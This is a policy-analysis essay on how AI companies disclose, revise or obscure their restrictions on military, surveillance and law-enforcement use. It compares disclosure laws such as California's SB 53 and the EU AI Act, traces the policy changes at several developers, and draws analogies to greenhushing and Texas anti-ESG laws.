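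Belcheva and colleagues point out that ambiguous wording lets a website change its practices without updating its policy, which is what a company worried about breaking its promises would want. However, the trend does not show that fear of liability caused it. Websites were also collecting more kinds of data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required them to explain more. Comparing commercial websites with those of charities and government bodies, many of which are outside the FTC's reach, would help. If liability was the main cause, the commercial policies should have become vague faster.

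*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined 74 versions of 11 AI providers' privacy policies. The policies averaged about 3,346 words, 53% more than general software policies published in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*. New features and differing regional rules explain part of this growth, so length alone is poor evidence of evasion.

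The experience with privacy policies suggests that companies facing liability keep publishing but word their policies more carefully. AI usage policies may develop differently, because nearly everyone is suspicious of a website without a privacy policy, while some customers prefer a model with few restrictions.

### Laws that rule out silence

Several governments now require AI developers to disclose their usage restrictions or safety rules. The table covers four sets of these requirements, from California, New York, the European Union (EU) and the White House Office of Management and Budget.

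| Rules | What the developer must disclose | Who receives it | Sanction for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | General restrictions on the use of a new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | The public | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | The public | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
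| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | The acceptable use policies that apply to a general-purpose model | Regulators on request, and companies that build the model into their products | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US budget office memo | The acceptable use policy for a language model | The agency buying it | None of its own, though an agency can end the contract over uncorrected violations |

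#### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish each model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use when they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

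A developer can comply with the first duty by reporting that it has no restrictions, so the law does not force anyone to ban surveillance. But the law does address the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders cannot tell a firm that is hiding something from a firm with nothing to reveal. If a developer's complete list of general restrictions contains no ban on surveillance, readers know that it has no general ban.

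They still cannot learn whether a particular contract contains a ban. The words "generally applicable" exclude terms negotiated with one customer, so a developer could publish a ban and privately exempt an agency, or impose a ban privately without publishing one. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

The penalties for false statements are narrower than the duty to disclose. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It does not include mass surveillance,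 so these provisions would not cover a lie about a surveillance ban. A large developer can also be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document", and California's attorney general might argue that a list containing such a lie was not compliant, but the FTC would have the more obvious case.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers added that defence while the bill was under debate and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

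New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and may not make materially false statements about their compliance, with the same exception for good faith, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state can enforce these penalties, because private citizens have no right to sue under the act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes.

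#### Europe and US government buyers

The EU AI Act mentions usage policies but doesn't require developers to publish them. Annex XI lists them among the technical documents that regulators can request, and Annex XII lists them among the information that a developer must give to companies building on its model. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its fines are far larger than the American ones. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1 billion for a company with turnover of $33 billion.

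*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo by the US budget office's director, says agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy whenever they invite bids for a language model. The requirement is meant to check that the model is truthful and politically neutral, not to protect people from surveillance. Agencies that want more information can ask what kinds of output the developer's filters block, which outsiders can rarely find out.

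Vought told agencies to make these requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract if the supplier refused to correct a violation. The memo has no separate penalty for lying, but a supplier that knowingly lied to get paid could still be liable under the False Claims Act, a general fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

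The Department of Energy (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause in a purchasing letter with the same title. A supplier must provide a use policy "applicable to Government and end users". It must also give advance written notice of safety policy changes likely to affect the model's accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the supplier fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

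This clause would show the agency its own terms, including any that differ from the public policy. California's law gives the public the general rules but not the special terms. Neither lets an outsider compare the general rules with the special terms to see what a government customer has negotiated. The federal rules are also in tension with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" memo, since civilian agencies must ask for a document listing the kind of restrictions that the Pentagon wants removed.

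### Anthropic's two safety documents

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it deceived nobody. A company that makes an ambitious promise in its framework therefore takes a legal risk it could avoid by promising less.

Anthropic has divided its commitments on catastrophic risks between two documents, both separate from its usage policy. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, "remains our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

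The documents overlap but do not cover all the same subjects. Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as setting thresholds for AI that automates research and development, but does not list that subject in its summary of the compliance framework. If this division is legally valid, Anthropic could miss a voluntary commitment on automated research without violating its SB 53 framework. It could also weaken the commitment without publishing the justification that California requires within 30 days of a material change to a framework.

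There is a reasonable case for not making every published commitment enforceable. If they all were, a careful lawyer would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would know less about what the company hoped to do. Some website operators have used a similar approach for years, presenting their privacy statements as notices and saying explicitly that they are not contracts.

But readers may not notice which promises are binding, and a company could earn trust from the more ambitious document while risking legal penalties only for breaking the other. Splitting promises between two documents still doesn't permit a company to lie. California's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, and the FTC can consider everything a company has told consumers.

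A court might also reject the division. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. The attorney general could argue that the company has published two frameworks and must comply with both.

### Whether vagueness moves into the wording

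A developer that has to publish its restrictions can still describe them vaguely. The GDPR was meant to prevent this in privacy policies by requiring "clear and plain language", and official guidelines warn against words such as "may" and "often". Belcheva and colleagues nevertheless found that policies became vaguer over the decade to 2019. Their data end less than two years after the GDPR took effect, so this is a limited test, but it gives little reason to think that a general demand for clarity is enough.

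California has been more precise about redactions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to publish test results and safeguards "redacted or summarized where necessary" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In documents that California's SB 53 requires, a developer may redact information only for specified reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But a developer that writes vaguely from the start has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out.

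California's fines alone are too small to give companies much reason to draft their frameworks carefully. Suppose a large developer sees a 20% chance that it will violate its framework once, and a 50% chance that the attorney general could then prove it. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A company has more to fear from shareholders, who could use an official finding against it as evidence in their own lawsuit.

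A disclosure law could also lead a company to drop a restriction. In the starting case of the earlier cost comparison, keeping the limit confidential costs the company least. If the law forbids that, publishing the limit costs 13 and dropping it costs 12, so the company drops it. The company would publish the limit if the gain in trust were above 4 instead of 3. Mandatory disclosure therefore works best for limits the public already values.

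Under SB 53, the company can avoid this liability more easily by moving the ban from its general policy into individual contracts. Its customers would still face the same limit, but the public would see one fewer restriction in the policy.

Lawmakers could make both vagueness and this kind of relocation harder by requiring developers to answer fixed questions. A developer might have to state, yes or no, whether it allows any customer to use its model for domestic surveillance, including under a negotiated contract. A false answer would be much easier to prosecute than a broken promise to act responsibly. Government customers might still object that the answer revealed classified work. If the state law included SB 53's exemption for federal contracts, a developer would not have to answer when its contract required secrecy.

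## How AI companies have changed, blurred or withheld their limits

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened a published limit on military or intelligence work, or made exceptions to one, before the government punished Anthropic in February 2026, so fear of that particular punishment cannot explain the changes. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published more detailed rules, though OpenAI's leave many of the hardest decisions to the company's judgment.

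### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2018 Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, it published a set of AI principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

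In the principles, Google listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. The weapons ban also covered any other technology used mainly to injure people or to directly help someone do so.

Google's principles left some room for interpretation. Software that finds objects in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, so Google could have argued that the principles allowed Project Maven. According to CBS News, Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to them. Google planned to keep working with the military on search and rescue and veterans' health care, and it warned that the list "may evolve".

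Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. Under the new principles, Google assesses "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" and promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The old principles used a similar test for technologies that might cause overall harm but ruled out weapons whatever their benefits, whereas Google now applies the test to everything, including weapons.

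Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about its annual progress report. The post describes the new principles at length but doesn't mention the list they replaced. Google writes that AI has become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies have published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Google still has usage policies for individual products, but it dropped the company-wide commitment.

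### OpenAI's deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says only that it updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

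The new wording was less clear about military work. When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say, but he said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, thought this left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, objected that the new policy stressed compliance with the law, although developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term raised the same problem two years later.

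Felix later said that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo suggested that the narrower ban could open up a lucrative defence market.

The edit may have changed OpenAI's wording more than its practice, because the company may not have been enforcing the old ban. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

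### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic kept its general rules but in June 2024 announced an exception for foreign intelligence analysis. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* listed combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns among the permitted uses.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In November 2024 the company announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It left the ban in the policy, so someone who read only that document would have thought all military use was still forbidden.

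Rewording a rule can raise doubts even if the company says the rule itself hasn't changed. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement use but said it still allowed and prohibited the same uses. Outsiders can compare the two texts but can't see whether Anthropic's staff now apply the rules differently.

### "Vague by design"

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on the company's military usage policies before leaving in June 2025. In February 2026, she wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that companies' public descriptions of what they allow are "vague by design". In her view, vague and frequently changing policies preserve "optionality" for a company's leaders. She thinks companies should be much more open with the public and their own employees.

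Shoker's main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg on 12 February that any use of the company's open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. OpenAI's role was to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. This is acceptable if the ban on developing weapons covers only the weapon itself, but if the ban covers any part of the chain from a commander's order to an attack, OpenAI's model is helping to build a weapon. The spokesperson's assurance fits both readings, and Shoker asks what the public is supposed to conclude from it.

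Shoker recommends being suspicious when a company says its technology isn't for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes, as Google did in 2018 when it described its object-detection software for Project Maven as "non-offensive". A weapons system includes the software that finds the target as well as the part that fires, and Shoker calls the trigger the least AI-like component.

She argues that Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons is also less firm than it looks. In his statement of 26 February, Dario Amodei suggested that he might support fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable enough. A company that sets a condition like this can drop the limit without changing its principles, and outsiders don't know how reliable the weapons would have to be.

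Shoker is unusually well placed to judge how OpenAI drafted its policies, but she says her views are her own and draw only on public reporting. She cites no memo or meeting in which anyone deliberately chose vague wording. If she is right, the vague wording was meant to keep future work possible rather than to avoid punishment.

### What nobody outside has seen

When Shoker wrote, the Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over the use of their models on classified networks. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, Claude was then the only model available there. The other three companies already supplied models for unclassified systems and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that work, though Axios did not specify which safeguards. A source said that lifting them hardly mattered on unclassified systems, where people would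 mostly use AI to make slides faster.

The public knows about xAI's terms mainly from unnamed sources. A senior official told Axios that one developer had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and another source identified the developer as xAI. These accounts don't show whether xAI kept any filters or other limits of its own. xAI did not respond to questions, and Google declined to comment on its talks. Officials were confident that Google and OpenAI would accept the same standard, but people familiar with the negotiations said that was far from certain.

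OpenAI signed its deal on 27 February and has published only extracts from it, though that is more than xAI has published. The extracts don't give the contract type, which determines what OpenAI can do if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Ordinary federal contracts follow a standard set of rules, including a process for settling disputes. According to Tillipman, much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are instead "other transaction" agreements. The standard dispute process does not apply to these, so a developer has only the rights it negotiated. If another contractor builds the model into its own product, some of the restrictions may also be in a separate commercial contract between the developer and that contractor.

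Outsiders know most about Anthropic's arrangements with the Pentagon, because the company sued. The court record shows which uses Anthropic allowed and that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, or quietly refused them and left, the public would probably know much less.

### New rules since the penalty

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles cover its existing work for the Pentagon and that staff from across the company helped develop them. It also describes them as consistent with the three restrictions OpenAI announced with its Pentagon deal, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

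The July principles are looser on weapons, however. The restriction announced in February was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". In the July principles, OpenAI refuses to support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". A person need not approve each action but must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Targeting work is "not categorically disallowed". A drone that chose its own targets within limits set by a commander would seem to break the February restriction but might satisfy the July principles.

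The principles are more informative about surveillance. They rule out using AI domestically to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer sensitive traits and use them against people. They also rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, though that ban depends heavily on what the law authorises.

OpenAI plans to apply the principles to one proposal at a time and build "case law". It has promised to share these precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow, but not with the public. Outsiders can therefore read the principles but not the decisions that show what "appropriate" means in practice.

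OpenAI's latest usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, similarly bans national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and allows OpenAI to grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to other restrictions. It is stricter about automation than OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which required human review of high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as law enforcement. The new version requires human review of "actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions.

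Anthropic has become more explicit too. Its October 2026 update extended the weapons ban to the software and components that make weapons work, and to arming drones and other autonomous vehicles, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026). Anthropic linked the update to misuse it had seen over the past year, and it had found several attempts to develop weapon guidance or control software with Claude. Customers also may not use Claude to decide or recommend whom the police should investigate or arrest, or whom prosecutors should charge. If Claude controls autonomous hardware that could hurt someone, a qualified operator must watch it and be able to stop it.

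The table sorts these changes by what each company did with its limit.

| Date | Company | Before | After | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No company-wide written limits | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Publishing |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | No harming people or developing weapons | Dropping the general ban, with vagueness about what remains |
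| June 2024 | Anthropic | General usage policy | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | Publishing an exception, with confidential contracts |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military use of Llama | US defence agencies and contractors may use it | Publishing an exception |
| February 2025 | Google | The 2018 list | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Dropping |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | No directing autonomous weapons | No use of force without "appropriate human judgment" | Publishing, in vaguer words |
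| October 2026 | OpenAI | Human review of high-stakes decisions | Human review of high-stakes actions, and approval rules for national security work | Publishing, with exceptions left to the company |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Weapons ban | Ban also names software, components and arming drones | Publishing |

No entry in the table is a clear case of a company keeping a limit but hiding it. Such cases would be hard for outsiders to detect, so the table probably understates how often this happens.

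### What broader comparisons measure

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues suggests that AI companies were becoming more secretive before the Pentagon dispute. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Scores that year ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The researchers changed their questions and the list of companies between editions, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, which have little to do with military restrictions. They scored much higher on usage policies.

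Klyman's comparison of 30 developers is useful mainly as a baseline. Only seven of them banned surveillance in 2024, two years before the government punished anyone for limiting it, so the Anthropic case can't explain why the other 23 had no ban. A researcher could repeat his count to see whether such bans have become less common.

#### When companies report users to the police

AI companies sometimes tell the police about a user's conversations without being asked. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported messages she had sent to Claude threatening to attack a sheriff's office. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

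Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined how clearly AI companies explain when they will disclose users' conversations to the state. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and similar documents from six US companies, and analysed 27 of these documents. Three of the researchers separately judged each company on eight points, such as whether it reports only imminent threats. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgments, and the majority decided the rest.

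| Company | Risks that may lead to a report | Does it say that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also threats to rights or property, and fraud | No |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | No |
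| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No |
| xAI | Harm to rights, property or personal safety | No |

OpenAI looks the most precise of the six companies about when it reports users to the police, but this depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice limits reports to imminent threats, while its privacy policy also lets it share information with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the notice because it deals specifically with reports to the police. If the privacy policy takes priority, none of the six limits its reports to threats to life or physical safety. None of the six discloses exactly which facts lead to a report, or promises to tell the user afterwards.

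These rules limit the company rather than its customers, but companies write both kinds in a similar way. A specific public notice reassures readers, while a broad clause elsewhere preserves the company's discretion. Cheon and colleagues suggest several likely reasons for the broad wording, including that companies cannot foresee every danger, that narrow criteria might miss a real attack, and that companies want to avoid liability. None of these reasons involves a government buyer that objects to the limit, so companies could have reason to use vague wording even without a threat from the Pentagon.

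OpenAI has disclosed more about its reports to law enforcement since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, and in April 2026 it published a notice saying that it may report a user who has not stated a target, method or time. The first figure it released was more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026, and regular publication is due from early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so the public cannot tell whether reports are rising.

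### Explaining the changes

#### Revenue

The prospect of government work probably best explains OpenAI's policy edit in January 2024. The old policy appeared to rule out working for any military, and the company connected the new wording with national security projects it wanted to pursue. Anthropic and Meta announced their exceptions so that government customers could use their models.

Revenue explains Google's removal of its pledge less directly. Google listed national security among the fields where organisations increasingly use AI, but did not mention any contract the pledge had prevented. The company had also done non-combat work for the military throughout the seven years the pledge was in force.

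#### Changed convictions

Executives may also have sincerely changed their minds about working with the military, even if they profit from it. Google argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". OpenAI says its approach evolved because AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats changed, and argues that democracies should not be left without powerful AI while their adversaries have it.

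The way a company announces a change is weak evidence of whether it sincerely changed its view. A company that has come to believe an old rule was wrong has little reason to hide its removal. OpenAI deleted its military ban without an announcement and described the edit as a clarification. Google explained its new thinking publicly but did not mention the list it had removed. But both companies may have held their new views sincerely and still wanted to avoid an argument with their staff, especially after Project Maven.

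#### Rivals' terms

A developer that refuses a military use may lose the sale without preventing that use. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026 that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want" (quoted by Tillipman). The remark is direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about a rival's terms when they defended the deal. Such competition explains why a company would accept weaker limits, but not why it would conceal them, because the Pentagon compares developers' terms during negotiations whether or not they are public.

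#### Fear of punishment

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic put pressure on its rivals. One side in the dispute acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the other three negotiations. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording within hours of the designation. Fear may have contributed to that decision, but the chance to replace a competitor may have too.

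OpenAI, however, announced its red lines along with the deal, added to the contract's wording after a public backlash, and published its principles in July. Anthropic, the company with the most direct experience of the penalty, made its public policy more detailed. The known changes since February do not show a general retreat from publishing limits, but two companies are a small sample, and the developers most afraid of the penalty may have published nothing.

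Public pressure seems to explain several decisions to publish. Google wrote down its principles after its employees protested. OpenAI tightened its contract after customers and AI workers objected, and explained its rules on reporting users to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In all three cases, critics said the company had too few limits or had acted too slowly.

Google made its change in February 2025, shortly after the new US administration took office. The timing is consistent with a general fear that the administration would dislike companies that refused military work, even though it had not yet punished one. The timing is equally consistent with Google expecting the administration to buy more AI.

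### Evidence that would show fear at work

The most direct evidence would be an internal message from a lawyer or executive proposing to remove or blur a public limit because of what had happened to Anthropic. A lawsuit, a leak or a former employee's testimony could reveal such a message. Shoker left OpenAI eight months before the penalty, so her account cannot show whether it led companies to remove or blur their limits.

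Researchers could also compare policies before and after 27 February 2026. Much of the material is already public, since OpenAI's changelog goes back to 2021 and Anthropic links to the previous version of its policy. Using Klyman's method, they could count explicit military and surveillance restrictions at developers with and without Pentagon contracts. Suppose the average fell from ten to six at developers with contracts, and from ten to nine at the others. The penalty might explain the additional fall of three. If the first group's rules on unrelated subjects, such as gambling, had become just as vague, a general change in drafting style would be a more likely explanation.

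Even a clear difference between the two groups could be due to revenue, because developers with Pentagon contracts also have the most to gain from dropping limits. The court rulings could help separate the effect of revenue from that of fear of government penalties. Judge Lin blocked most of the government's orders on 26 March, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation on 25 September. Both rulings changed the risk of refusing the Pentagon without much changing how much AI it wanted to buy. If fear drives the wording, policies should have become more explicit after March and more guarded after September. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic both published more detailed policies in October, although they may have drafted them before the September ruling.

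## What happened when firms went quiet about environmental and social commitments

Two AI companies are too small a sample to show whether punishment makes firms secretive. Researchers have studied much larger groups of companies whose commitments on climate, guns or diversity became costly. Many of these companies talked less about their commitments, and some also did less to meet them.

### How common greenhushing is

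The best-known figures on greenhushing, or keeping quiet about environmental commitments, come from South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy whose research popularised the term, according to Grist. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* (2024) reports that South Pole surveyed 1,400 sustainability executives and found that 58% of companies were deliberately cutting their climate communications because of greater regulation and scrutiny. South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure depends on what executives chose to tell it. EcoWatch notes that South Pole sought out companies with a head of sustainability for an earlier survey, so the results don't show how common greenhushing is among companies in general.

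Some evidence suggests that these companies were hiding their commitments rather than dropping them. South Pole told Grist that corporate climate pledges were rising sharply while more companies went quiet. In a Harvard Business Review study of 75 global companies, summarised by illuminem, 13% had retreated from their climate commitments and 85% were maintaining or speeding up their efforts, increasingly out of public view.

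*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, follows 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022 without relying on executives' accounts. It gives each company two scores a year, both from 0 to 1. The internal score covers 21 possible actions, such as choosing suppliers by environmental criteria. The external score covers 24 kinds of disclosure or public endorsement. If the most committed companies greenhush, the external score should start to fall once the internal score is high enough.

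Whether disclosure falls among the most active companies depends on the method. When the researchers sorted companies into ten bands by internal score, disclosure rose with each band through the top one. When they also controlled for how much each company had disclosed the year before, disclosure peaked in the sixth band and fell in the higher ones. When they fitted a curve instead, the peak was at a score of about 0.80 in most versions but at 0.45 in the version with the most controls. The average company scored 0.41, so a peak at 0.80 implies that only unusually active companies greenhush, while a peak at 0.45 implies that a large minority do. Controlling for past disclosure may also create part of the decline, because a company that already discloses nearly everything has little left to add.

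The paper attributes the fall to fear of damaging scrutiny, but its mathematical model suggests a milder explanation, which is that a company with an excellent reputation has little reason to seek attention even if nobody would punish it. Suppose a well-run company passes outside scrutiny 80% of the time and a badly run one 40% of the time. If the public initially gives a well-run company a 35% chance of being well run, scrutiny raises that estimate to about 45% on average. If the public starts at 90%, the average gain is less than one percentage point.

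Firms also stay silent for reasons that have nothing to do with punishment. Nieto-Garcia (2025), in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, says British service firms, including hotels, keep quiet partly because they fear for their reputation, but also because they lack confidence and rely too much on certificates to communicate their environmental work.

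### Utilities that understated their emission cuts

The best peer-reviewed evidence comes from *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), which compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that 54 American electric utilities reported between 1995 and 2003 with the cuts they actually made. The utilities reported their cuts to a voluntary government register with loose rules. They also had to file certified records of the fuel they burned, from which Kim and Lyon calculated their actual emissions. Kim and Lyon use "brownwashing" to mean understating a cut, such as reporting 100 tonnes after cutting 120.

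Many utilities reported their emission cuts fairly accurately, but some exaggerated them and others understated them. Kim and Lyon expected utilities to understate their cuts where shareholders had more power, because shareholders might see the cuts as a waste of their money. During the study period, several states deregulated their electricity markets, which ended the guaranteed return on utilities' investments and exposed the utilities to pressure from investors. Kim and Lyon compared each utility's reporting over time, using utilities in states that had not deregulated as a comparison group.

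Deregulation moved utilities' reports towards understatement by about 13% of the reported cut. A utility that had reported its cuts exactly would now report 100 tonnes for every 113 it achieved. Low profits added to the effect. In a deregulated market, a $1 billion fall in annual profit was associated with about 16 percentage points more understatement. Few of these utilities earned close to $1 billion, and a more typical fall of $288 million, one standard deviation, would add only 4.5 points.

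Kim and Lyon did not measure whether shareholders punished these utilities. They inferred the threat from other research, including a study in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emission cuts. The register also let utilities choose which projects to report, so some of the understatement may have been incomplete paperwork. Still, carelessness alone does not easily explain the pattern, because utilities had no obvious reason to become more careless when their markets were deregulated and their profits fell.

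Silence was also a poor guide to environmental performance. In earlier work that Kim and Lyon cite, utilities that joined the register reported cuts while their overall emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out reduced their emissions. Assuming the worst of silent firms, as Milgrom advised, would therefore have been wrong for the utilities as a group. However, the utilities that stayed out were more likely to be shrinking, which reduces emissions without any commitment to the climate.

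Outside scrutiny made utilities' reports more accurate by reducing both exaggeration and understatement, though the evidence on understatement is weaker. Fast-growing utilities tended to exaggerate, but this tendency was about two-thirds smaller in a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, than in one with no members.

### What Texas did to banks and fund managers

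US states have penalised companies for their environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies much more directly than shareholders have. Since 2021, legislators in 42 states have introduced 482 anti-ESG measures, and 21 states have enacted 52 of them, according to a count reported by ESG Dive.

Researchers know most about two Texas laws that took effect in September 2021. Senate Bill 13 stops public bodies from doing business with financial companies that "boycott" fossil fuel producers, and Senate Bill 19 does the same for companies that discriminate against the gun industry. Senate Bill 19 was partly a response to Citigroup, which in 2018 began limiting credit to gun shops that sold to people under 21, sold bump stocks or did not always run background checks. Citigroup's policy closely resembles an AI usage restriction because it set conditions on customers' behaviour, as a developer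 does when it bans the use of its models for surveillance.

*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) examines what happened to Texas towns, school districts and other public bodies that borrow by issuing bonds. Banks that stayed in this market filed letters with the state's attorney general confirming that they complied with the relevant state laws. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity left the market, where they had underwritten about 35% of the debt, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

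Garrett and Ivanov compared borrowers that had relied heavily on the five banks with borrowers that had not, before and after September 2021. They also compared Texas borrowers with similar ones in other states. Interest costs rose by up to 0.41 percentage points for borrowers that had raised most of their money through the departing banks. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. They did not estimate what Texas's penalty cost the banks.

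A bank that kept its policy but stopped publicising it would have had to lie to the attorney general to stay in this market. In the earlier cost comparison, the penalty therefore belongs mostly in *R*, the cost of having a restriction at all.

#### BlackRock's exit from the blacklist

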